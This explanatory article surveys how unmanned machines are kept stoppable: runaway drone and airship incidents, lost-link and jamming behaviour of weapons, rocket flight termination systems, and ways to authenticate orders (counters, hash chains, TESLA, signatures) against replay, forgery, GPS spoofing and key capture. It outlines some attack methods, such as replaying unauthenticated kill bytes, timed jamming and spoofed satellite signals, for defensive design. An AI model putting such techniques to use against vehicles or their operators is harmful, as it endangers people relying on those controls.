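A default has to work when other things have already gone wrong. In three American accidents, a machine lost contact with its operators and then its fallback failed too.

On September 13, 2009, operators lost control of an MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, on a combat mission over Afghanistan. A drone that loses its link normally circles until contact returns, but this one stayed on a course that would have taken it out of the country. A manned aircraft brought it down in a remote area, according to US Air Forces Central's *Reaper Crashes in Afghanistan* (2009). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010), citing a New York Times account of leaked Pentagon documents, reports that a fighter's missile knocked out the Reaper's engine and that the controller, who had regained the link at the last minute, steered it into a mountainside.

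The Reaper failed to switch from its mission to a holding pattern or a route home. The reason is less clear. Harwood reported in *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan* that an Air Force spokesman declined to speculate at the time. The Air Force could still stop the aircraft, but only because an armed fighter was within reach.

An MQ-8 Fire Scout, an unmanned Navy helicopter, strayed into restricted airspace near Washington on August 2, 2010. Operators in Maryland lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off. FlightGlobal (2010) reports that the helicopter should then have returned to base but flew north-west instead. It covered about 23 miles before the crew regained control through a second ground station. The Navy blamed a software anomaly.

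The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), drawing on a report in Aviation Week, says that a stray command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to begin its lost-link procedure. The command caused the software to abandon the procedure but did not restore control, and the helicopter flew on.

The third machine was an unmanned, radar-carrying airship in the Army's JLENS missile-warning system. A cable held it over a base in Maryland and supplied its electricity. On October 28, 2015, the cable broke. The airship drifted into Pennsylvania, trailing cable that damaged power lines and cut off electricity to 35,000 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Missing batteries among issues that caused Army’s runaway blimp in 2015* (2016).

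An automatic device should have deflated the airship and brought it down within two miles. It did not activate because the breakaway had cut off its main power supply and nobody had installed its backup batteries. A military spokesman told the Associated Press (2016) that the missing batteries did not cause the breakaway. Investigators traced the breakaway to a faulty pressure sensor, and Defense News' *After blimp’s wild ride, JLENS program will fly again, NORAD says* (2016) reports that they blamed the escape as a whole on a combination of design, human and procedural errors.

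A missing battery is easy to overlook because the fallback doesn't run in normal operation. A patrol boat's operator could find such a fault by deliberately cutting the link during trials and checking that the boat carries out every step of the fallback.

### Drones that finish an attack

Armed forces in Ukraine have strong reasons to prefer the opposite default, because anyone with a jammer could protect a target from a drone that stopped whenever it lost its signal. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) says that most unmanned systems still fall out of the sky or drift off course when they lose their link.

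The remedy is software that works without the link. CSIS describes automatic target recognition and navigation assistance as already routine in Ukraine. In a common setup, the pilot selects a target while the video feed still works, and the software steers the drone over the last stretch, where jamming is often heaviest. CSIS says that nobody has fielded a drone that handles an entire mission alone and that Russia's V2U has come closest, but the same paper also calls Russian systems already in use "fully autonomous".

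The longer a drone flies out of contact, the more the situation around its target can change. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers its last 500 metres in 18 seconds. The pilot has only just seen the target, so little is likely to change before impact, and a stop command would be missed only if the pilot had second thoughts within those 18 seconds. At the same speed, the 200-kilometre flight that UNN's specialist imagined would take two hours. During that time, a bus could park beside the target or the front line could move, and nobody could send the drone a stop command.

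A weapon that searches for its own targets needs still tighter limits, because its owner may not know what it will attack. US Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, calls for a weapon to end an engagement or seek further human input if it cannot stay within its set limits. A designer can apply the same idea by letting a jammed drone finish an attack the pilot has already approved but not start another.

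### Permissions that flicker

Jamming usually makes a link cut in and out, sometimes many times a minute, rather than disappear completely. If a weapon loses and regains permission to fire at the same threshold, it will switch back and forth. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, calls this "permission flapping". An enemy could exploit it by timing pulses of interference to influence when the weapon is allowed to fire.

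Oktenli proposes that a weapon lose permission at once but regain it slowly. Before restoring permission, the software should require a sustained period of good data, confirmation from an independent source, or a new order from the operator. This is a form of hysteresis, which engineers use to keep a thermostat from switching a heater on and off every few seconds. Restored permission should apply only to the evidence that justified it. If the weapon begins tracking a different target, for example, it must qualify for permission again.

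Cassini's timer did the reverse, reacting slowly to silence and ending its search as soon as one command arrived. The designs differ because a probe that enters safe mode over a brief gap in contact loses valuable observations, while a weapon that fires during such a gap may kill someone.

Slow recovery greatly reduces the time a weapon has permission on a poor link. Suppose one second in ten is bad, at random. A weapon that regains permission immediately has it 90 per cent of the time, in bursts that average ten seconds. If the rule requires 30 clean seconds in a row, the weapon has permission for 0.9³⁰ of the time, or about 4 per cent. If it requires 60, this falls to 0.2 per cent.

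The rule also makes it easier for an enemy to keep the weapon from firing. Jamming for one second in every 30 would prevent a run of 30 clean seconds, so the jammer could be off about 97 per cent of the time. Oktenli himself notes that intermittent interference can take fewer resources and be harder to locate than continuous jamming.

He considers a related objection, that enemies will protect themselves from attack by jamming continuously. He replies that letting a weapon keep full permission would not defeat the jamming, and that designers should decide in advance what it may still do with poor data. It might keep navigating, follow a target, relay information or return to a set area, and perhaps attack certain kinds of target that several onboard sensors can identify independently. Such a weapon remains useful under jamming, but it still cannot attack targets that need outside confirmation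 while the jammer is working.

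## How do flight termination systems stop a vehicle, and when do they fail?

Rocket and drone test ranges have stopped vehicles by radio for decades. A rocket that veers off course can reach people on the ground within minutes, so large rockets carry a flight termination system, equipment that ends the flight on command or automatically. In the United States, the Range Commanders Council, which represents the main test ranges, publishes common standards for these systems.

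### From tracking to destruction

A commanded termination has five steps. Sensors track the vehicle, a safety officer decides to end the flight, a transmitter sends a coded order, an onboard receiver decodes it, and an explosive charge detonates or the engine shuts off.

The Range Commanders Council's *Enhanced Flight Termination System Study* (2002) describes how flight termination worked at Cape Canaveral. An officer compared live data on the rocket with the limits for its mission and could send an ARM command followed by a DESTRUCT command. A central system passed these to a transmitter at the Cape or at another station, some as far away as Antigua and Newfoundland. Equipment at the antenna decoded the outgoing signal and reported back, so the officer could confirm that the right command had gone out. The rocket's telemetry also showed how strong the signal was at its receiver, so the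 officer had a good idea whether a command would get through before needing to send one. The owner of a patrol boat that is out of contact has no way to check this.

The onboard equipment has to survive whatever is going wrong with the rocket. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025) requires a predicted reliability of at least 0.999, with 95 per cent confidence, and requires that no single fault can disable the system. A rocket therefore normally carries two receivers, each with its own battery and cables, mounted far enough apart that one fire or explosion is unlikely to destroy both. Most ranges accept a delay of up to a quarter of a second between the command and the termination.

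In a liquid-fuelled rocket, the charges usually rupture the tanks and disperse the propellant. In a solid-fuelled rocket, they break open the motor casing, which drops the pressure and ends the thrust. Neither method should detonate the propellant. For an aircraft, the standard suggests that forcing the control surfaces into a position that makes it fall may be better than using explosives. In each case, the safe state is wreckage falling within a small, uninhabited area. Termination must be irreversible once it starts.

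Some systems also end the flight if the receiver loses a continuous signal from the ground station for longer than a set time. To avoid destroying a rocket because one receiver has failed, engineers can connect two receivers so that loss of signal ends the flight only if both lose it, while either can still act on an order to stop. This combines the two-receiver arrangements compared earlier for the patrol boat.

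### Why the system has its own radio and battery

On a cheap drone, the kill switch often shares the radio link the pilot flies with. According to the patent *Flight termination system for unmanned aircraft systems*, a pilot who loses that link also loses the kill switch, and a flight controller with a software fault may reject the kill command. The 2025 standard therefore calls for a termination system that works independently of every other system on the vehicle.

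A 2011 missile test shows why a flight termination system should work independently of the vehicle's guidance. An unarmed US Minuteman missile took off from Vandenberg in California and headed east over land instead of west over the Pacific. A former Air Force commander told O'Callaghan, a journalist writing for Aerospace America, that two parts of the guidance system gave conflicting readings of the missile's direction. Officers on the ground destroyed it using its termination system, which test missiles carry but nuclear-armed missiles do not.

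Marshall and Everson built a much simpler version at the US Army Research Laboratory for tests of up to eight drones at once (*Design and Implementation of a Wireless Kill-Switch System*, 2019). One operator cannot watch eight drones closely and may not be able to tell which one is misbehaving.

Each drone carries a small box with its own radio, battery and microcontroller. The box controls a relay, an electrically operated switch, on the wire that powers the drone's flight controller. When the operator flips a switch on the ground, the box opens the relay, the flight controller loses power, and the drone crashes regardless of what its flight software is doing. The box then sends back a confirmation. Another switch brings down all the drones together.

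The ground station also polls every box six to seven times a second. If a box misses 15 polls in a row, which takes a little over two seconds, its light goes out. The drone keeps flying, because the relay stays closed unless the box receives an order to open it. A flat battery or a lost link therefore can't cause a crash, but it leaves the operator without a kill switch. Marshall and Everson chose to risk a missed stop rather than a false one. That is reasonable on a closed range, where the operator can see the light go out and land the drone by other means.

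In ground tests, the relay cut the power within a fraction of a second at distances of up to 664 metres. But the drone's rotors kept spinning for about 2.5 seconds, because the relay cut power to the onboard computer and not to the motors' speed controllers, which had a separate supply. When all eight boxes replied at once, confirmations sometimes reached the operator late, but this did not delay the stop itself. Marshall and Everson had not yet tested the system in flight.

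The drones' messages are one byte long, which leaves no room for an authentication tag. They were made this short because a receiving radio could store only twenty messages of the usual 19 bytes and crashed on the twenty-first. Unless the radios themselves encrypt the link, anyone who recorded the byte that halts all the drones could replay it.

### From tones to encrypted messages

The first codes used on rocket ranges were not much more secure. In the four-tone system that the 2025 standard still includes, tones A and C together arm the charges, and tones A and B then end the flight. Anyone who knows the tones and has a suitable transmitter can produce them.

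For a long time, the main protection against intruders was transmitter power. The receivers use frequency modulation (FM), and an FM receiver locks on to the strongest signal it picks up, so an intruder has to overpower the range's transmitter. According to the 2002 study, ranges typically used kilowatt-level transmitters for this reason.

For more sensitive launches, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-making agency, assigned a secret sequence of tones. Technicians loaded it directly into the rocket and the ground equipment, and the range never broadcast the real commands in prelaunch tests. The NSA judged this adequate for the near future, but only if everyone followed the handling rules. The study called those rules cumbersome and unmanageable in practice, and recommended a new system that relied more on cryptography and less on procedure.

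The study proposed a digital message encrypted with Triple DES, a standard cipher of the time. The message contains a 16-bit number for the range, 4 bits for the transmitter, 20 for the vehicle, 12 for a counter and 6 for the command. One more bit for checking the link and five spare bits bring the total to 64, the size of one Triple DES block. The vehicle number stops a command for one rocket from destroying another, and the counter guards against replay. Contractors finished developing the receiver and ground equipment in 2007. The 2025 standard covers this receiver and has dropped the older secret-tone type.

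Secure commands also took longer to process. According to the study, the total time to process a command at Cape Canaveral was 262 milliseconds in the ordinary mode, 1,060 in the secure mode for unmanned rockets and 2,033 in the secure mode for the space shuttle. A rocket travelling at 2 kilometres a second covers about 1.6 kilometres in the extra time that the unmanned secure mode takes.

### Why a launch range is an easy case

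A rocket launch lasts minutes, and the range knows the intended path in advance, so it can put transmitters along that path, point antennas at the rocket and test the whole system just before take-off. The standard also lets the system disarm itself in flight once a stage reaches orbit or can no longer reach a populated area. A patrol boat's owner, however, needs to be able to stop the boat at any time during a month, across a sea where the owner can't build transmitter stations.

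Ranges have to deal with interference, but usually not with deliberate jamming. High power is much less useful against a jammer close to the vehicle. One Florida station used a 10-kilowatt transmitter and a steerable antenna to send a signal toward the rocket as strong as about 700 kilowatts radiated equally in every direction. Signal strength falls with the square of distance, so if the station is 500 kilometres from the vehicle and a jammer is 10 kilometres away, the jammer needs only about 280 watts to match it. Because the FM receiver picks up the strongest signal, an enemy with a slightly stronger jammer could block a destruct command or, if loss of signal triggers termination, destroy the vehicle.

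### Autonomous termination

Brian Hall of NASA told O'Callaghan that a human operator typically takes three to five seconds to decide whether to end a flight, while an automatic system needs only milliseconds. A rocket moving at 2 kilometres a second travels 6 to 10 kilometres while the operator decides.

An autonomous flight termination system decides on board whether to end a flight. Before launch, safety staff set flight limits, such as boundaries the rocket must not cross. Mobility Engineering's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable* describes how NASA's version compares data from several sensors with these limits during the flight and terminates the flight if the rocket has a problem it can't correct. The system needs no radio command, so it still works when the rocket is over the horizon.

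A SpaceX Falcon 9 flew from Cape Canaveral with an autonomous flight termination system in 2017. Autonomous termination has since made launches much easier to schedule, because the ground equipment for commanded termination often took 72 hours to set up for a different rocket. It also lets rockets fly routes that the ground stations were not placed to cover, such as south from Florida.

An onboard termination system can also prevent some false stops. In May 2017, a safety officer in New Zealand ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron at an altitude of 224 kilometres after losing contact with the rocket. The company later traced the lost data to a programming error in ground equipment. An onboard system with its own sensors would not have needed that data.

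The drawback is that nobody can respond to a situation the rules left out. If a ship strays under the flight path, a safety officer with a radio could end the flight early or hold off until the debris would miss the ship. With a purely autonomous system, people make all their decisions before launch. After that, the system can reliably stop the rocket automatically, but nobody can order a stop or override the system.

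Leaving termination to human judgment also carries risks. In February 1996 a Chinese Long March 3B drifted off course straight after lift-off and crashed near a village. The Chinese government reported six deaths, but independent reports suggest hundreds. The rocket had a termination system, but Wayne Eleazer, a retired US Air Force officer, told O'Callaghan that China chose not to use it for fear of hitting valuable buildings near the launch site. If he is right, the failure was a human decision, and the system itself could have worked.

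By default, the 2025 standard keeps a person able to command flight termination. An autonomous system may supplement the human-commanded system, but may replace it only with specific approval for each mission, vehicle and range. The autonomous system must also have at least two independent sources of tracking data, because an error in its position could cause it to destroy a healthy rocket or fail to destroy a dangerous one. Reviewers from outside the development team must check its software, which must not contain undocumented features.

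### Two runaways in 1956

On August 16, 1956, the US Navy launched a Hellcat, an old fighter converted into a target drone, from Point Mugu in California. According to The X-Hunters' *The Battle of Palmdale*, controllers tried to steer it towards the target area over the Pacific, but it did not respond to radio commands and turned towards Los Angeles.

Two Air Force interceptors tried to shoot down the Hellcat drone. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Battle of Palmdale’* reports that they fired more than 200 rockets at it and missed every time, damaging property on the ground. The rockets also started brush fires. The drone flew on until it ran out of fuel and crashed in the desert.

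Here detection worked and the controllers sent commands, but the drone either did not receive them or could not act on them. The fallback, destroying it from outside, also failed. Today's standard addresses this kind of accident by requiring a manned aircraft converted into a target to have at least one termination path independent of the link used to fly it.

In December of the same year, the US Air Force launched a Snark, an early long-range cruise missile, from Cape Canaveral. It strayed off course, did not respond to a destruct command and disappeared towards Brazil. Either the missile did not receive the command or it received the command but the command had no effect, and the outcome alone does not show which. Modern range receivers can report by telemetry which commands they have decoded, so a safety officer could now tell the difference.

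### Starship's 40 seconds

SpaceX's Starship carried an autonomous termination system on its first full test flight, from Texas on April 20, 2023. The rocket left its expected path and the system issued a destruct command, but Starship broke up only after an "unexpected delay", according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's letter closing the investigation (FAA, 2023).

The delay was about 40 seconds, according to O'Callaghan, compared with the quarter of a second that most US ranges accept. SpaceX said all the detonators had fired as expected. Elon Musk, its chief executive, said the system took far too long to rupture the tanks, and that thicker air at lower altitude had probably helped to break up the rocket. Detection, command and receipt had all worked, but the charges did not do enough damage. Testing each detonator would not have revealed this, because the fault was in the estimate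 of how much explosive it takes to break up a rocket of that size.

The pieces fell into the Gulf of Mexico. If the rocket had gone off course just after lift-off, it could have reached a populated area during the same delay.

The investigation produced 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the termination system. SpaceNews reports that SpaceX said it had made the system more reliable, and OPB's *A 'successful failure'* (2023) says the company fitted larger explosive charges. On the next flight, that November, mission control lost contact with the upper stage, and SpaceX said the termination system had triggered.

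## How can a machine tell a genuine order from a forged one?

A machine that checks orders with a nonce must first transmit a fresh random number. A patrol boat keeping radio silence or an underwater drone that can only receive cannot do this. It has to check an order using only the message and what it carries on board, such as keys, a clock and a record of earlier orders. For spacecraft, ESA's *Anti-replay protection mechanisms* (2023) recommends sequence numbers, timestamps and unique message identifiers. These work without a reply from the machine, but they rely on its clock or memory being correct.

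### Counters and timestamps

A counter blocks replayed orders but not delayed ones, and it can make a machine reject genuine orders after too many messages are lost. The Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), through which space agencies agree on communication standards, sets an upper limit on the counter as well as a lower one. Under CCSDS's *Space Data Link Security Protocol* (2021), a draft of its current standard, a receiver discards any message whose number is too far ahead of the one it expects. The range of numbers it accepts, called the window, allows for predicted gaps in transmission. Suppose the navy sends ten messages at each daily contact and the window is 50. After a little more than five days of jamming, the boat would reject its owner's genuine orders even once the jamming stopped. A machine that works out of contact needs a window large enough to cover all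 the messages it could miss during its longest likely silence.

A timestamp lets the machine reject orders that have been delayed too long. *Message Signing (Authentication)* describes how MAVLink, the format many small drones use to exchange messages with their ground stations, combines a timestamp with a counter. Each signed message must carry a later time than the previous one on the same link, and that time must be no more than a minute behind the drone's own clock. If a genuine message carries a time ahead of the drone's clock, the drone moves its clock forward to match.

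These rules make the clock hard to turn back. But a drone may take its time from satellite navigation, and a false time far ahead of the real one would make it reject its owner's orders as stale. The drone's saved time can also be out of date. PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, part of the manual for a widely used open-source autopilot, explains that the drone saves the time only when it shuts down properly. Most users pull out the battery instead, so after a restart the saved time usually goes back to the day someone installed the key. Until the drone gets the right time from another source, an old recorded order may look current.

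### Codes that work once

The navy could instead give the boat a list of random codes before departure, each with a fixed meaning such as "halt" and each valid only once. Engineers have proposed such codes for destroying missiles in flight. The boat needs no clock to check a code, but captors who read its memory would have every unused one.

A one-way function *F*, which is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse, solves that problem. The boat stores *F*(code) instead of the code. When a code arrives, the boat applies *F* to it and compares the result with the stored value. Captors who find *F*(code) cannot recover the code from it.

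In *Password Authentication with Insecure Communication*, Lamport (1981) wanted to let a user log in to a computer a thousand times over a line that an intruder could tap. He considered storing a thousand values at both ends, but that would have used a lot of memory for the time. He also considered having each message carry the value needed to check the next one, but that scheme fails if one message is lost, because the receiver then cannot check the message that follows.

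He solved this by generating all the codes from a single secret, applying *F* repeatedly to produce a hash chain. Suppose the navy uses one to renew the patrol boat's three-day permit during a 30-day patrol. It picks a random secret *x*, applies *F* to it 30 times, and loads only the result, *F*³⁰(*x*), into the boat. The code for day 1 is *F*²⁹(*x*), the code for day 2 is *F*²⁸(*x*), and so on to day 30, when the code is *x* itself. To check the first code, the boat applies *F* to it once and compares the result with *F*³⁰(*x*). It then stores the new code and uses it to check the next.

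Suppose jamming blocks the contacts on days 5 and 6. The last code the boat accepted was day 4's, *F*²⁶(*x*), and on day 7 it receives *F*²³(*x*). Applying *F* once gives *F*²⁴(*x*) and applying it again gives *F*²⁵(*x*), neither of which matches. The third application gives *F*²⁶(*x*), which does match. The boat accepts the code as genuine and as day 7's, and it renews its permit just before the old one lapses, without needing the two codes it missed.

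An enemy who records day 7's code can calculate every earlier code, but would have to reverse *F* to find day 8's. Captors who read the boat's memory learn nothing more, because it holds only the starting value and codes that the navy has already broadcast. Like any renewal, day 7's code needs a fixed expiry time, so it should extend the permit only to day 10, however late it arrives.

Lamport also dealt with a computer that crashes and restarts from an old backup. If the boat's computer fails on day 12 and its backup dates from day 9, the restarted computer would accept the codes for days 10 to 12 again, and an enemy may have recorded them. To prevent this, the boat refuses every code before day 13's, which it can still check by applying *F* four times.

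A chain's code authenticates only itself, not the message sent with it, which is a serious limit. If the navy sent a new course with the day's code, an enemy who intercepted the message before it reached the boat could attach the code to a different course. Chain codes therefore suit orders with one fixed meaning, like "renew" or "halt".

### Publishing the key afterwards

An authentication tag does protect the content of an order, but boats that share a key could forge orders to one another. Digital signatures avoid this at a cost in computing. Perrig, Song and colleagues (2005), in *Timed Efficient Stream Loss-Tolerant Authentication (TESLA)*, put shared-key methods at 1,000 to 100,000 times more efficient than signatures. Their protocol, TESLA, uses such methods but publishes each key after the sender has finished using it. For the patrol boats, it could work like this:

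1. Before departure, the navy makes a hash chain of keys. It loads the chain's starting value into every boat, with a timetable of when it will use and publish each key.
2. At the noon contact, the navy broadcasts an order with a tag made from a key that it will publish at 12:05.
3. Each boat checks that 12:05 cannot yet have passed, allowing for the largest possible error in its clock. If it might have passed, the boat discards the order. Otherwise it stores the order without obeying it.
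4. At 12:05 the navy broadcasts the key. Each boat checks that the key belongs to the chain, recalculates the tag, and obeys the order if the tag matches.

Once the key is public, anyone can make a valid tag with it, but by then no boat will accept a tag made with that key. A boat that misses the key can calculate it from any later key in the chain, but the order has no effect until the boat receives one. A jammer who failed to block the order at noon can therefore try to block the key at 12:05, which could delay a halt until the next day's contact.

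TESLA depends heavily on the machine's clock. The patrol boat's clock may drift by about 130 seconds in 30 days, so a five-minute delay between sending the order and releasing the key is long enough. But if someone has set a boat's clock ten minutes slow, the boat will treat a key that is already public as still secret and obey an order forged with it. With an ordinary signature, a wrong clock can lead a boat to accept an old order, but not a forged one. TESLA is therefore a poor choice for a machine that gets its time only from radio signals an enemy could imitate.

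### Capture and message size

Capturing one boat exposes any secret key it shares with others. The navy could limit the damage by giving each boat its own key, but an order to 20 boats would then need 20 tags of 16 bytes each, or 320 bytes in total. One 64-byte signature, the same size as four tags, would be enough for all 20 boats.

Signatures on orders do not protect the boat's replies. The boat has to carry its own secret key to authenticate its confirmations, and captors who extract that key can falsely report that the boat has halted. The navy then has to revoke the key before trusting another message from the boat.

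Satellites commonly use shared keys, which is reasonable because hardly anyone can capture a satellite in orbit. Managing keys is harder in a constellation. CCSDS's *Space Data Link Security Protocol* (2024), a report explaining the standard, notes that separate keys for every pair of satellites may become impractical as the number of pairs grows. Sharing one set of keys is simpler, but a single leak would then expose the whole constellation.

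The size of the authentication data matters most on a slow link. A submerged drone may have to receive its orders by sound or very low-frequency radio, both of which carry little data. Links designed to resist jamming also tend to be slow, because they spread each bit over a wide band of frequencies or repeat it many times. The figures in the table are for a hypothetical link that carries 10 bytes a second without error correction and has an independent 99.9 per cent chance of delivering each byte correctly. They cover only the authentication data, not the order itself.

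| Authentication data | Size | Time to send | Chance that all of it arrives intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAVLink signing block | 13 bytes | 1.3 seconds | 98.7% |
| Typical tag | 16 bytes | 1.6 seconds | 98.4% |
| 256-bit hash-chain code | 32 bytes | 3.2 seconds | 96.8% |
| Common digital signature | 64 bytes | 6.4 seconds | 93.8% |
| Large quantum-resistant signature | 4,627 bytes | 7 minutes 43 seconds | 1% |

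The last row comes from a design for drones proposed in *Post-quantum authentication for MAVLink C2*, a discussion on the ArduPilot developers' forum. Large quantum computers could forge the signatures in common use today. The proposed replacement resists such forgery but is 72 times as long. When another member objected that putting such a signature on every message would be untenable, the designer replied that only critical commands, such as arming, disarming and changing mode, would carry it. Routine data would get a 40-byte code.

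That division is sensible on a fast link, but on a slow one it would attach the longest signature to the orders that most need to arrive quickly. A hash-chain code for halting would be much shorter and does not rely on mathematical problems that quantum computers could solve.

MAVLink keeps its block short by cutting the tag to 48 bits, which gives a random guess about one chance in 281 trillion of being right. This is good enough here because an attacker has to send each guess to the drone, and trying them all at a thousand a second would take nearly 9,000 years. A key made from a short password, which the protocol also allows, would be much easier to guess.

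### Genuine orders in a false setting

An enemy who cannot forge an order may still choose which genuine orders arrive. Suppose the navy sends order 18, "patrol the strait", and then order 19, "hold fire, friendly ships in the strait". If the enemy jams only order 19, the boat follows order 18 and has no sign that anything is wrong. When order 20 arrives, the boat can detect the gap in the numbering, but that may be a day later. The navy can reduce the danger by putting the complete current instructions in every order, so the boat never has to combine two messages. Encryption also helps, because an enemy who cannot read the orders has more trouble picking the right one to jam.

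Orders that set limits of place or time also depend on the machine's estimate of its location and the time, and many machines get both from satellite navigation. Civil GPS signals had no authentication in 2012, when a University of Texas team tested how this affected a drone at White Sands, New Mexico. Scientific American's *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace*, the researchers' account of the test, gives the drone's price as $80,000.

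Checking the drone's orders would not have helped against the GPS spoofing described in *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012), because nobody touched the command link. From 620 metres away, the team broadcast counterfeit GPS signals that the receiver of a drone hovering at about 60 feet accepted as real. The receiver then reported movement that had not happened, and the autopilot corrected for it by flying the other way. In the last tests, the false signals drove the drone downwards while a safety pilot stood ready to take over.

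The team showed only short-term control. Shepard and colleagues found that making a drone crash by spoofing its GPS is not hard, but steering it precisely is, because the attacker has to know its true position to within metres at every moment. *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014) later gave the academic account of this work. UT Austin reported that the Texas researchers carried out a similar attack on a superyacht at sea in 2013 to find out how difficult it was and how easily the bridge instruments could reveal it.

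A few months before the tests, in December 2011, Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone with only minor damage. An Iranian engineer said Iran had jammed the drone's command link, which made it head for home on autopilot, and then fed it false positions until it landed in Iran. Shepard and colleagues called the claims "highly questionable" because the drone should have been navigating by encrypted military signals, which are extremely hard to imitate. They added that some experts thought it might have switched to civil signals when jamming blocked the military ones.

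The Texas test does not settle the question because it used a civilian drone and civil signals. UT Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* said the Iranian case had underscored the fear of such attacks without proving it. A later review, *On GPS spoofing of aerial platforms*, still calls the claim unverified and controversial. If the engineer was right, the drone's lost-link procedure made it vulnerable, because jamming alone was enough to make the drone rely on its satellite receiver to get home.

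Europe's Galileo satellites have offered authenticated navigation messages on their civil signals since 2025, using a form of TESLA. The receiver must start with a roughly correct clock of its own, and an attacker who rebroadcasts genuine signals with a delay may still be able to shift the position it calculates.

The patrol boat should therefore check satellite navigation against other instruments, such as its compass, speed log and depth sounder. It can also check the time against its own clock. The clock's specification allows an error of up to 130 seconds during the patrol, so the boat should refuse any larger correction received by radio. An attacker could then shift the boat's time by a few minutes at most, which hardly matters for a three-day permit.

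### What satellites and drones do in practice

Until CCSDS published its security standard in 2015, each space mission that wanted to authenticate commands had to invent its own method. The standard provided a common way to attach a tag and a sequence number to every command, and optionally to encrypt it. ISO adopted it as an international standard in *Space data and information transfer systems* (2016). Equipment that fully complies has to offer this protection for the main types of command, but CCSDS says the user is "free to use them or not".

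Some missions have not authenticated their commands. Willbold (2026) describes the first systematic security analysis of the onboard software of real satellites, which a team in Germany published in 2023. The team obtained the firmware of three satellites, including ESTCube-1, a retired Estonian student satellite. It had no authentication, so anyone with a suitable ground station could have sent it commands while it was working. A working station cost less than $10,000 by then.

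OPS-SAT, a European Space Agency test satellite, had software that could authenticate commands, but its builders had switched that function off on one of its two command radios. The other radio was protected, but this did little good because an attacker could use the unprotected one. The third satellite, Flying Laptop, encrypted its commands but did not authenticate them. Encryption hides an order's contents, but it does not by itself prevent an attacker from replaying a recorded order, and with some ciphers an attacker can alter an order without being able to read it.

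The team also surveyed 19 satellite professionals, who gave details of 17 satellites. Nine of these had some measure to keep outsiders from taking control, three had none, and for the other five the respondents did not know or would not say. In five cases the measures included keeping the message format secret, which protects a satellite only until someone works the format out. The researchers concluded that most small satellites in low orbit, outside the big constellations, have no command protection. Their survey is too small to show that, but it shows that unprotected satellites are not rare. IETF's *scsp URI and SCSP* (2026) says that many older, commercial and small missions still send unauthenticated commands, but it is weak evidence because it is a draft proposal, which anyone may submit.

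Similarly, PX4, autopilot software used on small drones, leaves message signing off by default, and switching it on has no effect until the owner installs a key. A public vulnerability record dated March 31, 2026 covers this default. According to the vulnerability database GCVE (2026), when signing is off, anyone who can reach the drone's message link can send it any command, including one that opens direct access to its onboard computer. The US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the potential impact as total and knew of no attacks. NIST's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026) classes the flaw as missing authentication for a critical function.

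Signing was already available, so the weakness was the default setting. Signing does make work for owners, because every ground station needs the key and a drone with a damaged key will reject its owner's orders. MAVLink suggests that a ground station searching for such a drone could still display its reported position, marked as untrusted. PX4 stores the shared key on a removable memory card, so anyone holding the drone can read the key or turn signing off by removing the card. This is convenient for a hobbyist but dangerous for a military fleet that shares one key.

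### When the owner sends the wrong order

Authentication shows who sent an order, but a genuine order can still be a mistake. In November 1982, NASA controllers sent new software to the Mars lander Viking 1 to improve how it charged its ageing batteries. The new data overwrote information that the lander used to point its antenna at Earth, and NASA never regained contact. The Soviet Union lost its Mars probe Phobos 1 in 1988 after controllers sent a faulty command that switched off the thrusters that kept its solar panels pointed at the Sun.

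No signature or hash chain would have stopped either command. Controllers can rehearse an order on a copy of the machine, and the machine can reject values that make no sense, such as a course across dry land. It can also load new software for a trial period, keeping the old version and going back to it unless a second genuine message confirms the change within, say, three days. With such a trial period, a lander that had pointed its antenna the wrong way would have undone the mistake by itself. The navy could use one for the patrol boat's software updates, but not for its stop orders, because an enemy could restart a halted boat by jamming the confirmation.

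## Who holds the keys, and what if they are lost or captured?

Anyone who holds the navy's private key can command its patrol boat, and if the navy loses its only copy, nobody can. Measures against loss often make theft easier. For example, a second copy in another safe protects against a fire that destroys the first, but a thief can then steal the key from either safe.

### A key's life

A secure device ashore generates the patrol boat's key pair from random numbers. While the boat is in port, a technician loads the public key into it by cable, then sends a test order to check that the boat accepts it. Loading the key needs as much care as storing it, because someone could substitute another key during loading. The private key stays in the device ashore, which uses it to sign orders until the navy replaces the key and destroys every copy.

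In *Recommendation for Key Management*, draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, Barker and Barker (2025) suggest replacing private signature keys after one to three years and keys that grant permissions within two years. They prefer that no human ever sees a key in readable form. They also want a record of everyone who gains access to a key, so that investigators can work out when a leak happened and who could have caused it.

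Replacing keys regularly limits how long a stolen key stays useful, even if nobody notices the theft. This is easy for a boat that returns to port every month, but a satellite that operates for 15 years and changes keys every two years would need seven replacements, all by radio.

### USS Pueblo

On January 23, 1968, North Korea captured USS Pueblo, a US Navy intelligence ship, with ten cipher machines aboard. According to NSA's *Cryptographic Damage Assessment* (1969), the crew had 30 to 45 minutes to destroy the machines. They used sledgehammers and fire axes but left most of the pieces on the deck, and they began destroying one machine only after the North Koreans had boarded. The ship could not use four of the ten because it no longer had current keys for them.

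NSA judged the danger from the lost machines to be minimal because they could not decipher messages without the right keys. Its *Possible Damage Resulting from Compromise of Technical or Personnel of the Pueblo* explains that for 30 years the United States had tried not to make its security depend on protecting the equipment. The keys came on printed lists and punched cards, and operators changed the settings at least once a day. The day after the capture, Washington told everyone who shared the ship's main keys to stop using them. It also replaced the keys for later months that the ship had been carrying.

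The old keys caused more trouble. Navy rules required the crew to destroy each month's keys by the 15th of the following month, but those for November and December were still aboard. The Navy had mailed the ship a list authorising their destruction, but the Post Office had returned it undelivered. Officials assumed the crew had destroyed the keys anyway, so nobody reviewed the messages those keys protected. They learned otherwise only when the crew came home 11 months later. Anyone who had recorded the November messages could by then have read them, and the agency thought the Soviet Union might have done so.

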